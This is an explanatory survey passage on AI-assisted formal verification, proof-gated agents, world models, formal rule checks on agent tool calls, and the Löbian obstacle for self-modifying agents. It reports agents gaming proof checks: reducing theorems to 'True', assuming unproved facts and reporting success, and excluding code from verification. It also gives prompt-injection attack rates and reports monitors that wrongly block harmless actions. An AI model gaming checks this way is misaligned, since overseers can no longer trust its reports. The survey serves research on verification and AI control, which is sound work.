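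Agents sometimes made the proofs easier by changing the code. In five runs, they replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications, and they proved all 250. With the original algorithms, the same agents proved only 201. The new code was less efficient. A proof-gated agent makes the same trade when it chooses a slightly worse action because its proof is shorter.

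### Systems verified with AI

In 2026, AI agents also verified software that people had written for other purposes, or rebuilt it in verified form. The table lists the largest projects.

| Project | Size | Time or human effort | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert4Lean, a C compiler | 392,000 lines of Lean, including proofs | one expert, six weeks | parsing, assembling and linking |
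| xv6, an operating system kernel | 6,657 lines of code, 1.6 million lines of proof | 102 days | that programs keep making progress; that processes cannot leak data |
| Security software in Ada/SPARK | 77,700 lines of code, 49,280 proof obligations | about 16 hours of supervision for three of the modules | for most modules, everything except freedom from run-time errors |
| 123 open-source libraries | 180 million lines of proof | – | almost everything except freedom from crashes |

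CompCert is a compiler with a proof that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C source program allows. Its first version took about three person-years. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved CompCert's core from the proof assistant Rocq to Lean using many agents in parallel. One expert sent the agents 1,071 messages, only three of which contained technical direction. The agents had the original proofs to follow, much as the Fermat agents had a textbook account.

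In the first translation into Lean, agents reduced 1,091 theorem statements to "True", which is trivial to prove, and the Lean files still compiled. Other agents found these errors by comparing the files with the originals. Reviewing and repairing definitions and statements used 59% of the recorded tokens, while the main stage of proof writing used about 27%. Wang and colleagues think they could have stopped reviewing earlier, since they found the last error with wide consequences in the third of 11 rounds.

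GPT-6 Astra then had 24 hours to make the compiler produce faster programs while keeping its correctness theorem. It added three optimizations, each with a proof. Across 29 test programs, running time was 11.7% lower than with the original CompCert. The proofs guarantee that the optimized programs still behave correctly, but the evidence that they run faster comes from measurements, some of them on programs the agent had used to tune its changes. Proving that a change does no harm and testing whether it helps may suit many of an agent's changes to its own code, but it would not satisfy a target theorem in which speed counts towards utility.

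*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) points out that most proof benchmarks built from Rocq projects leave out concurrency and shared memory, which make real software hard to verify. The teaching operating system xv6 has both. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code to verify the xv6 kernel on a detailed model of the processor, down to the bytes of the compiled program. They found 11 bugs in the process. They were much more involved than the CompCert expert, and their prompts contained about three times as much text as their paper.

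Their main theorem describes what may appear on the screen when a user types certain commands. If the user types "echo hello world", the theorem permits only "hello world" or one of a few error messages. But a kernel that never produced any output would also satisfy the theorem, much as the empty list satisfies a weak sorting specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ruled this out by running the system.

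The project on open-source libraries was much larger but proved less about each program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, for inputs under 64 MB on a model of the processor and operating system. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 750,000 lines per entry point.

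The entry points came from fuzz harnesses, small programs that call a library with random inputs to look for crashes. *Pre-QED* (2026) criticises this way of obtaining specifications because each harness covers only one sequence of calls. The proof would not apply to a program that calls the same functions in a different order.

### Bugs that survived the proofs

In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), agents wrote cryptographic and networking software in SPARK, a version of the language Ada with solver-based checking. For one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, supervising the agent took about six hours, compared with six weeks for a junior developer to do similar work. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative.

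One agent swapped two fields in the formula for deriving encryption keys in SSH, a protocol for secure connections. The solver proved every obligation, because none of them covered the formula. The mistake was discovered when the program failed to exchange an encrypted message with OpenSSH, a widely used implementation. In another case, an agent told the verifier to assume facts that it could not prove and then reported success. Philipp forbade this, and the agent later excluded pieces of code from verification instead. A proof-gated agent's checker would have to reject both such assumptions and such exclusions automatically.

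A verified compression program had similar gaps. In *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's creator presents a version of the widely used library zlib that an AI converted to Lean. The theorem proved about it states that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged in both directions would also satisfy this theorem, but de Moura reports that the new version passed zlib's test suite.

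The kirancodes.me blog post *log who watches the watchers* describes an attempt to find bugs in this program. According to the results quoted by jmason.ie (2026), the code was remarkably robust apart from two bugs, both outside the proofs. One let an attacker make the program stop working, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in the C++ code that runs compiled Lean programs.

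### Why programs lagged behind mathematics

On small tasks, program verification has caught up with competition mathematics. EasyProver solves 99.6% of PutnamBench and 100% of VERINA. Verification still lags on tasks like those in AEGIS and Vero, and there are four common explanations.

Models have seen less verified code than formal mathematics, which probably mattered for specialised provers. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 500 proofs from real Lean software projects and found that provers tuned for Mathlib did poorly. A shortage of examples might also explain why GPT-5 did so much worse in Verus than in Dafny, though Rust's strict memory rules could be another reason. But EasyProver used a general-purpose model without extra training, so a lack of data can no longer be much of an obstacle for small programs.

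Programs also change, while the statement of a theorem usually stays fixed. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that individual proofs were less frustrating than design choices that later forced the author to rewrite several definitions and proofs. Current agents seem to cope fairly well with changing programs. In 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra produced 106 versions of the Lean compiler with complete proofs, about one every 14 minutes. In Vero, 13 runs succeeded only when the agent could write its own code, and 17 only when the code was fixed, so that freedom helped about as often as it hurt. Vero does not test long-term maintenance, which may be harder.

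A third explanation, that program proofs require tedious case analysis, accounts for their length but probably not for their difficulty. The xv6 proof has about 240 lines for each line of source code, whereas Tan cites ratios of 3 to 10 for earlier verified systems. But agents handle tedious work well, and edge cases were the easiest category in AEGIS. In Vero, the hardest specifications were those that required an output to account for all the relevant inputs. These need an invariant that covers the whole computation, which splitting the problem into cases does not supply. Finding that invariant is much like finding the key lemma in a mathematical proof.

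Incomplete specifications differ from the other three because they make proofs easier, which raises the scores. They explain why verified software can still fail. In mathematics, many people may examine one statement and then use it for years, but nearly every program needs new specifications. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications and models become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this view, but the effort the CompCert agents put into checking statements supports it.

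An agent can avoid much of this difficulty if it is only improving a program that already works. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes agents that look for a faster program and a proof that it is equivalent to the old one. The old program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write down what it is for. *LARK* (2026) takes a related precaution for programs that run on graphics chips. It fixes the theorem before anyone sees the new code, so an agent's mistake can make the proof fail but cannot change the theorem. Because the old program is the specification, the new one keeps its bugs, and the agent cannot make improvements that change the program's behaviour.

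## Proving that an action in the world is good

A programming language fixes exactly what a piece of code will do. Nothing comparable fixes what will happen when a robot carries medicine to a hospital ward. To prove that such an action is good, an agent needs a formal model of its surroundings. The model has to list the possible outcomes w, give the probability P(w | o, a) of each one after observation o and action a, and assign each a utility u(w). The target theorem then compares two sums of this form, one for the proposed action and one for the fallback:

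EU(o, a) = Σ P(w | o, a) · u(w)

Supplying all this is laborious even for a toy world. Kumar and Fallenstein worked on an agent for Botworld, a simulated world in which robots build, inspect and reprogram one another. Although Botworld has complete and exact rules, each of the proposer's proofs had to include a formal copy of it and a utility function over its games. An agent in a hospital would have no complete set of rules to copy. The software that handled the Botworld definitions took disproportionately longer as their number grew. Kumar and Fallenstein's 2017 slides call specifications for AI "still unclear" and end with "Specifications Needed!"

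### Comparing two plans without calculating their value

Schmidhuber's observation that a comparison can be easy when the calculation is hopeless helps most when two plans are nearly the same. Suppose plan A is to deliver a box of medicine. Plan B is to scan the barcode first, ask a nurse if it doesn't match the order, and otherwise carry on as in plan A. Let m be the probability of a mismatch and c the cost of scanning. After a mismatch, let x be the expected utility of asking and y that of delivering anyway. Whenever the barcode matches, the plans have the same results apart from the cost of the scan, so those results cancel:

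EU(B) − EU(A) = m · (x − y) − c

If scanning causes no loss (c = 0), and asking after a mismatch is at least as good as delivering anyway, the difference cannot be negative. The prover can show this without the value of m or any information about what the medicine does for the patient, but it needs the premise that scanning changes nothing else, for instance that the robot never drops the box while turning it over. If c is above zero, the prover also needs numbers. With m = 0.01 and an advantage of 0.5 from asking, plan B is better only if c is below 0.005.

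This shortcut fails when each plan does better in some circumstances. Suppose an ambulance's fallback route, by side streets, takes 15 minutes. The main road takes 10 minutes if it is clear and 30 if it is jammed, and each minute of delay does equal harm. If the probability of a jam is q, the main road takes 10 + 20q minutes on average, so it is at least as good as the side streets only if q is at most 0.25.

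If the agent's axioms say only that q lies between 0.2 and 0.3, no prover can prove the target theorem or its negation. If the designers add the axiom q = 0.24, the proof is one line of arithmetic. But if a football match has raised the real q to 0.4, the main road takes 18 minutes on average, and the agent, relying on a valid proof, makes the worse choice.

### Proposals that count on automated proof

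Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that AI will make proofs of safety routine. Finding a proof is a search problem, and AI had already mastered chess and Go, which require enormous searches. Checking a proof is easy, and they mention a checker for the Metamath proof system with only 300 lines of code. People could therefore require an AI system to prove that each action it recommends is safe, even if nobody understands the system. Tamper-resistant hardware would check the proof before a drone took off or a machine synthesised DNA.

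They divide software work into discovering an algorithm, writing a specification, writing the code and proving it correct. In 2023 they thought the last two steps were the hard ones, and they wanted people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. Their forecast about code and proofs has held up well, at least for small programs.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that proof is the only safe course. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every situation compatible with a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful hostile AI may find. This is right for a computer with finitely many states and a complete formal description. But when the axioms describe the surroundings only partly and no proof exists, it follows only that the axioms allow a violation.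 In the ambulance example, the axioms allow q = 0.3 even if the real figure is always 0.2.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a broader family of designs. A world model describes how the system and its surroundings may behave, a safety specification states which behaviour is acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee can be a formal proof or a comparable assurance. The world model can be incomplete, but it should cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more than can really happen as a precaution.

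This caution protects the guarantee but widens the provability gap. Suppose a car can actually stop within 45 metres, but its model allows for any stopping distance from 40 to 60 metres. A prover using this model can prove that the car will stop before an obstacle 70 metres away. It can't prove this for an obstacle 55 metres away, although driving on would be safe for the moment.

Bounding the difference between two actions' values can prove that one is better even when separate bounds on each value can't. Suppose the fallback is worth t and the alternative is worth t + 0.05, where t depends on the weather and may be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. Separate bounds put the fallback between 0.5 and 0.7 and the alternative between 0.55 and 0.75. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove which action is better. Subtracting one value from the other cancels t and shows that the alternative is always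 better by 0.05.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, set out to put these ideas into practice through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and ends in late 2027. ARIA wanted to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Nine teams were to develop such guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

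Rapid progress in AI then changed the plan. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this work, and it later moved the £18 million to building tools. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had come to expect many of the necessary abilities to arrive soon "by default". ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application.

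ARIA's programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*, attributes the second change to the fast advance of openly available AI. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. Neither source cites the difficulty of modelling the physical world, so the change is only weak evidence for critics who think such modelling is hopeless. But the programme will now produce fewer tests of whether they are right.

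One specification Ammann describes is close to a target theorem. It caps the probability of harm from an action, relative to doing nothing. If utility is 0 when the harm occurs and 1 otherwise, expected utility is 1 − P(harm). Proving that an action is no more likely to cause the harm than doing nothing is then the same as proving the target theorem with "do nothing" as the fallback. An action can pass this test without being useful.

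Ammann also wants AI to find certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. A classic kind is the Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system. If the number is zero only in the desired state and shrinks by at least a fixed percentage at every step, the system must approach that state. For a heater that halves the temperature error e every minute, e² works because it falls to a quarter of its value each minute. If a neural network controls a power grid, nobody may be able to write down such a function, but another network might learn one, and a small program could then check it.

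In December 2026 ARIA was still building and testing its open-source toolkit. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory teams working on languages for world models, probabilistic specifications and certificates. One applied team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

Eight cybersecurity projects have received £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay about the programme, describes eight-week rounds in which an independent team attacks what the projects produce. The attacks can expose a false assumption that every proof relied on.

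### How closely a model must match the world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) gives the fullest criticism of these proposals. His basic objection is that a proof applies to symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software of the Perseverance Mars lander but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

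He also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. To predict precisely what a new virus would do to people, one would have to simulate it inside a human body for years. In 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulation would need data about its starting point. Researchers at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain and produced 1,400 terabytes of data, so a whole brain would take 1.4 billion terabytes at that rate.

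The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, agrees about biology and says such proofs would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The speaker likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

One reply is that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than his opponents make. A commenter on his post notes that they proposed DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. For a fixed list of sequences, the proof would mostly concern the machine and its software, and would not require simulating a body. This is a good reply, but the guarantee is weaker, because the machine could still make a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

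Omohundro makes a similar point in the comments on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*. He says that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, and that his main concern is protecting infrastructure from attack by AI. Another commenter accepts that a program can come with a proof of its own behaviour, but doubts that anyone could prove it harmless to everything else. A series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. A proof that ruled this out would have to describe every system the program might affect.

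This is a serious problem for an agent whose fallback is to do nothing, because every side effect of the proposed action then counts in the comparison. When an agent compares two similar plans, the effects they share cancel, but an action shares few effects with doing nothing, so this fallback may favour actions with small effects.

Omohundro also replies that physicists already know the laws governing everyday events and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. Other commenters dispute how well the laws of particle physics connect to events like water freezing. This dispute matters less than it may seem, because an agent that knew every law of physics would still need to know how much traffic was on the main road.

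A more promising answer is to measure how wrong the model is. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models whose error they can measure and whose behaviour a program can analyse formally. If the model's estimate of expected utility is never off by more than ε, an action is certain to be at least as good as the fallback when its estimate is at least 2ε higher. With ε = 0.05 and a fallback estimated at 0.50, an action estimated at 0.55 no longer qualifies, but one estimated at 0.70 does.

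It is hard to find an ε that will remain correct, because past data can support an estimate but no proof can show that the future will resemble the past. Yu (2026) adds in *Towards Safe World Models* that errors in observation, memory, evaluation or execution can lead to unsafe decisions even when predictions are accurate. The ε would have to allow for all of these errors.

Dickson's remaining objection is that, even with a valid proof about a DNA synthesiser, a buyer can't easily tell whether the machine they received matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Inspection and tamper-resistant hardware can reduce this doubt. The same doubt applies to the hardware that runs a proof-gated agent's own checker.

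### Checking an agent's actions against rules

Most existing systems that formally check AI agents' actions check only whether they obey rules. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested one such system with five Qwen language models. The models handled simulated customer requests for a shop, an airline and a phone company by calling software tools, for example to issue a refund. The three businesses' policies contain 45 rules, written in 583 lines of Lean. A tool call goes through only if at least one rule permits it, it meets every requirement, no prohibition applies, and the system has all the data it needs to decide.

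Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that the program's decisions match the formal meaning of the rules. They also tested the system on attacks that try to make agents misbehave. In those tests, agents could read data but had no permission to change anything.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| **Customer requests** | | |
| Forbidden calls that changed data | at least 33 | 0 |
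| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| **Attack tests, read-only** | | |
| Successful attacks by direct instruction | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Successful attacks hidden in data the agent reads | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| **Phone company only, attack tests** | | |
| Successful attacks by direct instruction | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | about 75% | about 75% |

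The check did little harm when the rules suited the work. The small drop in completed tasks on customer requests could easily be due to chance, and legitimate tasks at the phone company rarely required changing anything. Elsewhere, the read-only permissions blocked useful work along with the attacks, because many attacks and most useful work require the agent to change something.

The number of blocked calls is a poor measure of how much harm the check prevented. On customer requests, the check stopped 1,702 calls over two sets of runs. Without it, only 28 of 1,390 runs included a forbidden call that changed data, so most of the blocked calls would probably have done no damage. Two rules that were stricter than the written policies stopped 164 of the calls, about 10%, that those policies gave no reason to block.

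Other measurements of wrongly blocked actions are scarce. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites earlier work in which formal monitors caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that can refuse a call if it finds no way to undo it completely. The system blocked 1,745 decisions, but nobody labelled them as harmful or harmless, so the share of mistakes is unknown. In the airline tests, it most often blocked flight changes and reservation cancellations, which customers often want.

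Mistakes in the rules can also block good actions forever. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a program that turns written policies into rules and checks them for structural defects. The program repaired or rejected 29 of 79 draft rules for an airline and seven of 53 for a shop. Nine of the drafts would have permanently blocked a tool because they referred to information that the tool never receives. *Soteria* (2026) reports that formalizing the policies for each of three benchmarks took a few hours, and that a later audit still found wrong and missing rules.

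All these guarantees concern compliance with formal rules. With the check in place, Sankar and colleagues' agents failed 29% of the customer tasks, although every call they made obeyed the rules. The check also does not cover the text of an agent's replies, and attacks that did harm through that text still succeeded in 30.2% of the customer-service and travel runs, compared with 41.0% without the check.

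*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) comes closest to a proof-gated agent. In its design, every tool call must come with a Lean proof that the call keeps a contract, whatever response it gets. A trusted program writes the statement to prove, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid. In the main example, an agent booking a family trip may spend at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10.

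If the agent has committed €900, it can prove that another booking of up to €1,100 stays within the budget. It doesn't have to prove that the hotel is worth the money, or that the family would prefer it to a cheaper one. For the hotel's quality, the proof uses a rating from an AI model that both parties choose in advance. Under the contract this rating counts as true, so no proof can show that it is wrong.

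### What stronger provers have changed

Better provers have had little effect on the measured results for rule checks. Sankar and colleagues' system constructs all its proofs when someone builds the policy, then only evaluates the rules for each call. NOMOS uses no prover. In the read-only tests, agents completed 12.5% of legitimate tasks and lacked permission to do the rest, so a stronger prover would not have raised that figure.

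In one experiment, Sankar and colleagues used proof search to recover blocked actions. They took 252 calls that the check had refused because of a wrong value, such as a refund to the wrong payment method. Lean searched a fixed list of small changes and, in 88 cases, found one that it could prove permissible, typically in two milliseconds. A longer list might help more than a stronger prover, since the search only covers changes on the list. The agents later made the corrected call in 22 of the 88 cases, and six of those tasks still failed.

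A strong prover is more useful under a proof-carrying contract, because the agent may take any action that it can prove keeps the contract. For example, the agent could try to prove that a delivery plan meets its deadline under every combination of delays the model allows. With a weak prover, it might manage this only for simple plans, so a stronger prover could let it choose a better plan. Ciliberto and colleagues expect agents to use learned provers in this way.

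Strong provers also make more detailed models practical. Designers used to keep models simple partly because proofs about complicated ones took too much work. Now that AI agents can verify an operating system on a detailed model of a processor, a similarly detailed model of a power grid may be worth building. More detail, if accurate, could let an agent prove that more good actions are good.

Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs long before it helped much with modelling the world. He has been right so far, although language models now draft rules and parts of world models. Ammann, Tolmach and Klaus expect specifications and assumptions to need the most human attention. A live traffic report could help the ambulance choose a road, whereas a better prover would not help it.

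## Proving that a modified agent is still good

Fallenstein and Soares devised their architecture for agents that rewrite their own code, and proofs about code need much less guesswork than proofs about traffic or patients. But when the modified agent will itself act on proofs, a new difficulty arises from logic rather than from missing data.

### Why an agent cannot trust its own theory

Suppose that action a replaces the agent with a successor. The successor will make an observation o′ and leave its own fallback, fb′(o′), only for an action that comes with a proof in a theory T′. Fallenstein and Soares show that the current agent's theory T can prove the target theorem for a from three premises:

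1. The value of a is the average value of what the successor goes on to do, allowing for a chance that something interferes with it.
2. If the successor always took its own fallback, the result would be at least as good as the current agent's fallback.
3. Whatever the successor does is at least as good as its own fallback.

The first two premises describe the environment. The third looks easy. By inspecting the successor's code, T can prove that the successor either takes its fallback or has a proof in T′ that its action is at least as good. To conclude that the action really is as good, T needs a principle of trust, for every statement φ of this kind:

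if T′ proves φ, then φ

The designers rely on this principle informally when they argue that the original agent is safe. The agent has to prove the principle inside T, which it can't do if T′ is the same theory as T. When φ is "0 = 1", the principle is equivalent to the consistency of T, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem no consistent theory of this strength proves its own consistency.

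Löb's theorem (1955) is the stronger result that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T proves φ. To see why, suppose T proves this implication, and let T′ be T with "not φ" added as an axiom. Then T′ proves that T does not prove φ, which is equivalent to proving that T′ is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T′ is therefore inconsistent, so T proves φ.

If T could prove the principle for all of the successor's observations and actions, T would also prove that every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. The fallback would then be the worst possible policy, which is false in any case of interest. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. ("Tiling" agents approve the construction of very similar agents, which repeat like tiles.)

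A stronger prover cannot overcome the obstacle, because the proof it would need does not exist. Adding the principle for T as an axiom gives a stronger theory, but that theory cannot prove its own version of the principle.

Limiting the length of proofs does not remove the obstacle either. For one fixed limit and one statement, T can prove that the statement is true if it has a proof within the limit, at worst by checking every string up to that length. But a general argument covering all large limits is constrained by a bounded form of Löb's theorem, which Critch proved in 2019 and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates. Suppose T proves that, for every k above some size, φ(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. Then T proves φ(k) itself within k symbols for all sufficiently large k.

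A Gödel machine has a further problem, because its fallback is to carry on as a Gödel machine. It cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent, in which case it could "prove" the case for any action, including the best one available. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the machine therefore cannot prove that any action is strictly better than carrying on.

Too much trust is also dangerous. An agent might want a button pressed and not care when. It could reason that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later, so waiting is fine. If every later version reasons the same way, nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent using ZFC cannot complete the argument, so it presses the button now. A good solution to the Löbian obstacle would have to keep this advantage.

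### Changes an agent can still approve

Löb's theorem rules out the general argument from trust, but a proposer may still prove directly that a particular change is good. The simplest such change leaves every decision the same. Suppose the fallback is to keep the present code, and the proposer offers a version that uses less memory. The proposer proves that the two programs make the same decisions, so the two sides of the target theorem are equal, or the new version scores higher if memory counts. T doesn't have to be provably sound, because any bad decision it led to would appear on both sides. Learned provers already produce proofs of this kind for compilers and other software.

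A better proposer is harder to approve. Suppose the old proposer finds proofs in 60 of 100 possible situations, and a new one finds the same proofs plus ten more. Nothing changes in 90 situations, but in the other ten the successor will take a new action instead of its fallback, and the agent has to prove in T that these new actions are good. With only 100 situations, the agent can run the new proposer on all of them in advance and copy the ten new proofs into its own. It then has a proof of each inequality and does not need the principle of trust.

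This method works in principle for any finite number of situations, but 100 yes-or-no sensor readings allow about 10^30 of them. The obstacle rules out the short argument that would cover them all at once. A learned prover might find something in between, such as a proof that the successor takes only a few kinds of action and that each kind is good. How often such proofs exist is an open question, and probably depends on how the successor is built.

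Another approach is to keep the proof checker fixed. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar consider an operating system that can replace itself but must never overwrite a certain file. Each update must come with a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement, and a simple comparison confirms that the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, is unchanged. The designers establish once, from outside the system, that the checker and its logic are sound. Because the replacement mechanism must stay the same, the system can never improve it.

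The theorem prover Milawa relaxes this restriction by letting a user replace its entire proof checker, given a proof that the old checker can prove everything the new one can. The new checker may be much faster, but it cannot prove any additional theorems.

A proof-gated agent will always miss some improvements. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) construct a program that runs the agent's gate on its own code, then gives a wrong answer if the gate accepts it and the right answer if the gate rejects it. A gate that never accepts a bad change must reject this program, so the program gives the right answer and is an improvement the gate has missed. They also show that any sound proof-checking gate misses infinitely many improvements, though this doesn't establish whether any of them matter much.

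### Successors with weaker theories

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each later theory add the principle that everything the previous theory proves is true. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and can no longer approve a successor this way. If an inaccessible cardinal exists, all these theories are consistent.

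Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory because no version can approve another as strong as itself. In practice, the limit may matter less than it seems. An agent that started a billion levels up could rewrite itself every second for about 32 years before running out of levels, and the theorems it could no longer prove would mostly concern the consistency of other theories.

A cleverer construction never runs out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had found an infinite sequence of theories in which each one proves that the next is sound. The theories are consistent, but they also prove some false statements. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a sequence without this defect, which came out of work with Paul Christiano in 2013. Each theory Tₙ is Peano arithmetic plus one axiom:

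if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent

For any particular n, Tₙ proves by calculation that the condition holds, and so proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The condition prevents circularity because, if ZFC were inconsistent, the chain would stop at the first n that encodes a contradiction. That Tₙ would be equivalent to Peano arithmetic, and each earlier theory would add to it only the claim that the next theory is consistent. Fallenstein uses this to show that the whole sequence is consistent if ZFC is.

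Consistency is weaker than soundness, but it is enough for goals of the form "at every time, a checkable condition holds". Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proves that the agent will never destroy the world, but the agent does destroy it at some time. If the environment is computable, Tₙ₊₁ can also prove that this happens, by calculating events up to that time. Tₙ₊₁ would then be inconsistent, but Tₙ has proved that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. Tₙ can therefore conclude that the agent will never destroy the world.

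Fallenstein and Soares put some utility comparisons into this form. Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step, and the steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. After ten steps, the remaining steps can add at most 1/1,024 in total. The new theorem to prove is that at every point, the utility the action has produced so far, plus the most it could still produce, is at least what the fallback has produced by any time. If the action is worse than the fallback, a long enough calculation will show it, because the remaining steps eventually add too little to make up the difference.

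Mathematical logicians have worked out how much trust such sequences can support. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay with showing that there is a computable sequence of sound theories in which each theory proves the next consistent. Another computable sequence supports trust in statements such as "every request eventually gets an answer". But Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no computable sequence supports trust in all statements one level more complex, such as "every kind of fault eventually stops for good". A designer would therefore do well to state an agent's goals as simply as possible.

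Even when a suitable sequence of theories exists, Peano arithmetic cannot prove that each theory in it proves the next one consistent. Each agent can approve its own successor, but it cannot prove in this way that all later agents will be able to approve theirs.

### Large cardinals in a proof assistant

In 2015 Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a principle of trust in HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, using a formal copy of that logic inside itself. For a chosen statement, their program produces a theorem that if the inner copy proves the statement, then the statement is true. The theorem assumes that an inaccessible cardinal exists, which gives the inner logic a large enough universe of sets to describe. The inner proof is not allowed to use this assumption, so a successor could not justify trusting its own successor in the same way.

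One solution is to assume many such cardinals, each inside a larger one. Let Safe(t, v) mean that system v and the versions it permits behave safely through t updates. The replacement mechanism accepts v only with a proof that, for every t, the existence of t nested cardinals implies Safe(t, v). The current system can then prove Safe(t, v) if t + 1 nested cardinals exist. Each update uses up one cardinal but also leaves one fewer update to prove safe, so every version can use the same rule. The existence of a still larger infinity, called a Mahlo cardinal, guarantees all the cardinals this needs.

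Set theorists often study the assumption that inaccessible cardinals exist. Lean's logic proves the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers as ZFC with infinitely many of these cardinals. An agent using Lean could therefore approve a successor whose logic assumes only 1,000 of them, and that successor could approve one whose logic assumes 999.

Fallenstein and Kumar left the self-replacing system itself for future work. Claude has already written a proof that relates everything a Lean checker accepts to a model in set theory, so learned provers could make the system much easier to build, but they cannot remove the need for the assumptions.

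Agents that reason with probabilities might avoid the obstacle. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that it does not apply to such agents, and they sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. However, Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system runs into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems do.

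### Amin's gated tower

The modifiable interpreter that Amin presented at the logic conference LICS in 2026 belongs to a reflective tower. In this stack of interpreters, each level runs the one below and can change how that level applies functions, provided Lean has checked a proof that the change is a conservative extension. *lean-emerald*, one of Amin's implementations, also has a setting that accepts everything, which shows what the gate prevents:

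| Program | Original interpreter | With multiplication added | With doubling added as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+ 1 2) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (2 3 4) | no result | 24 | 48 |
| **The gate's decision** | | **admits the change** | **refuses the change** |

Adding multiplication only fills a gap, while doubling changes the value of 1 + 2. Amin also proved that if a program worked on the original interpreter and does not itself modify the tower, it keeps its value after any series of admitted changes.

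The tower does not solve the Löbian obstacle, because conservative extension is a weaker property to prove. The proof compares what two interpreters do with the same call, and it does not have to show that whatever Lean proves is true. Lean is also outside the tower, so changes to the tower cannot affect it.

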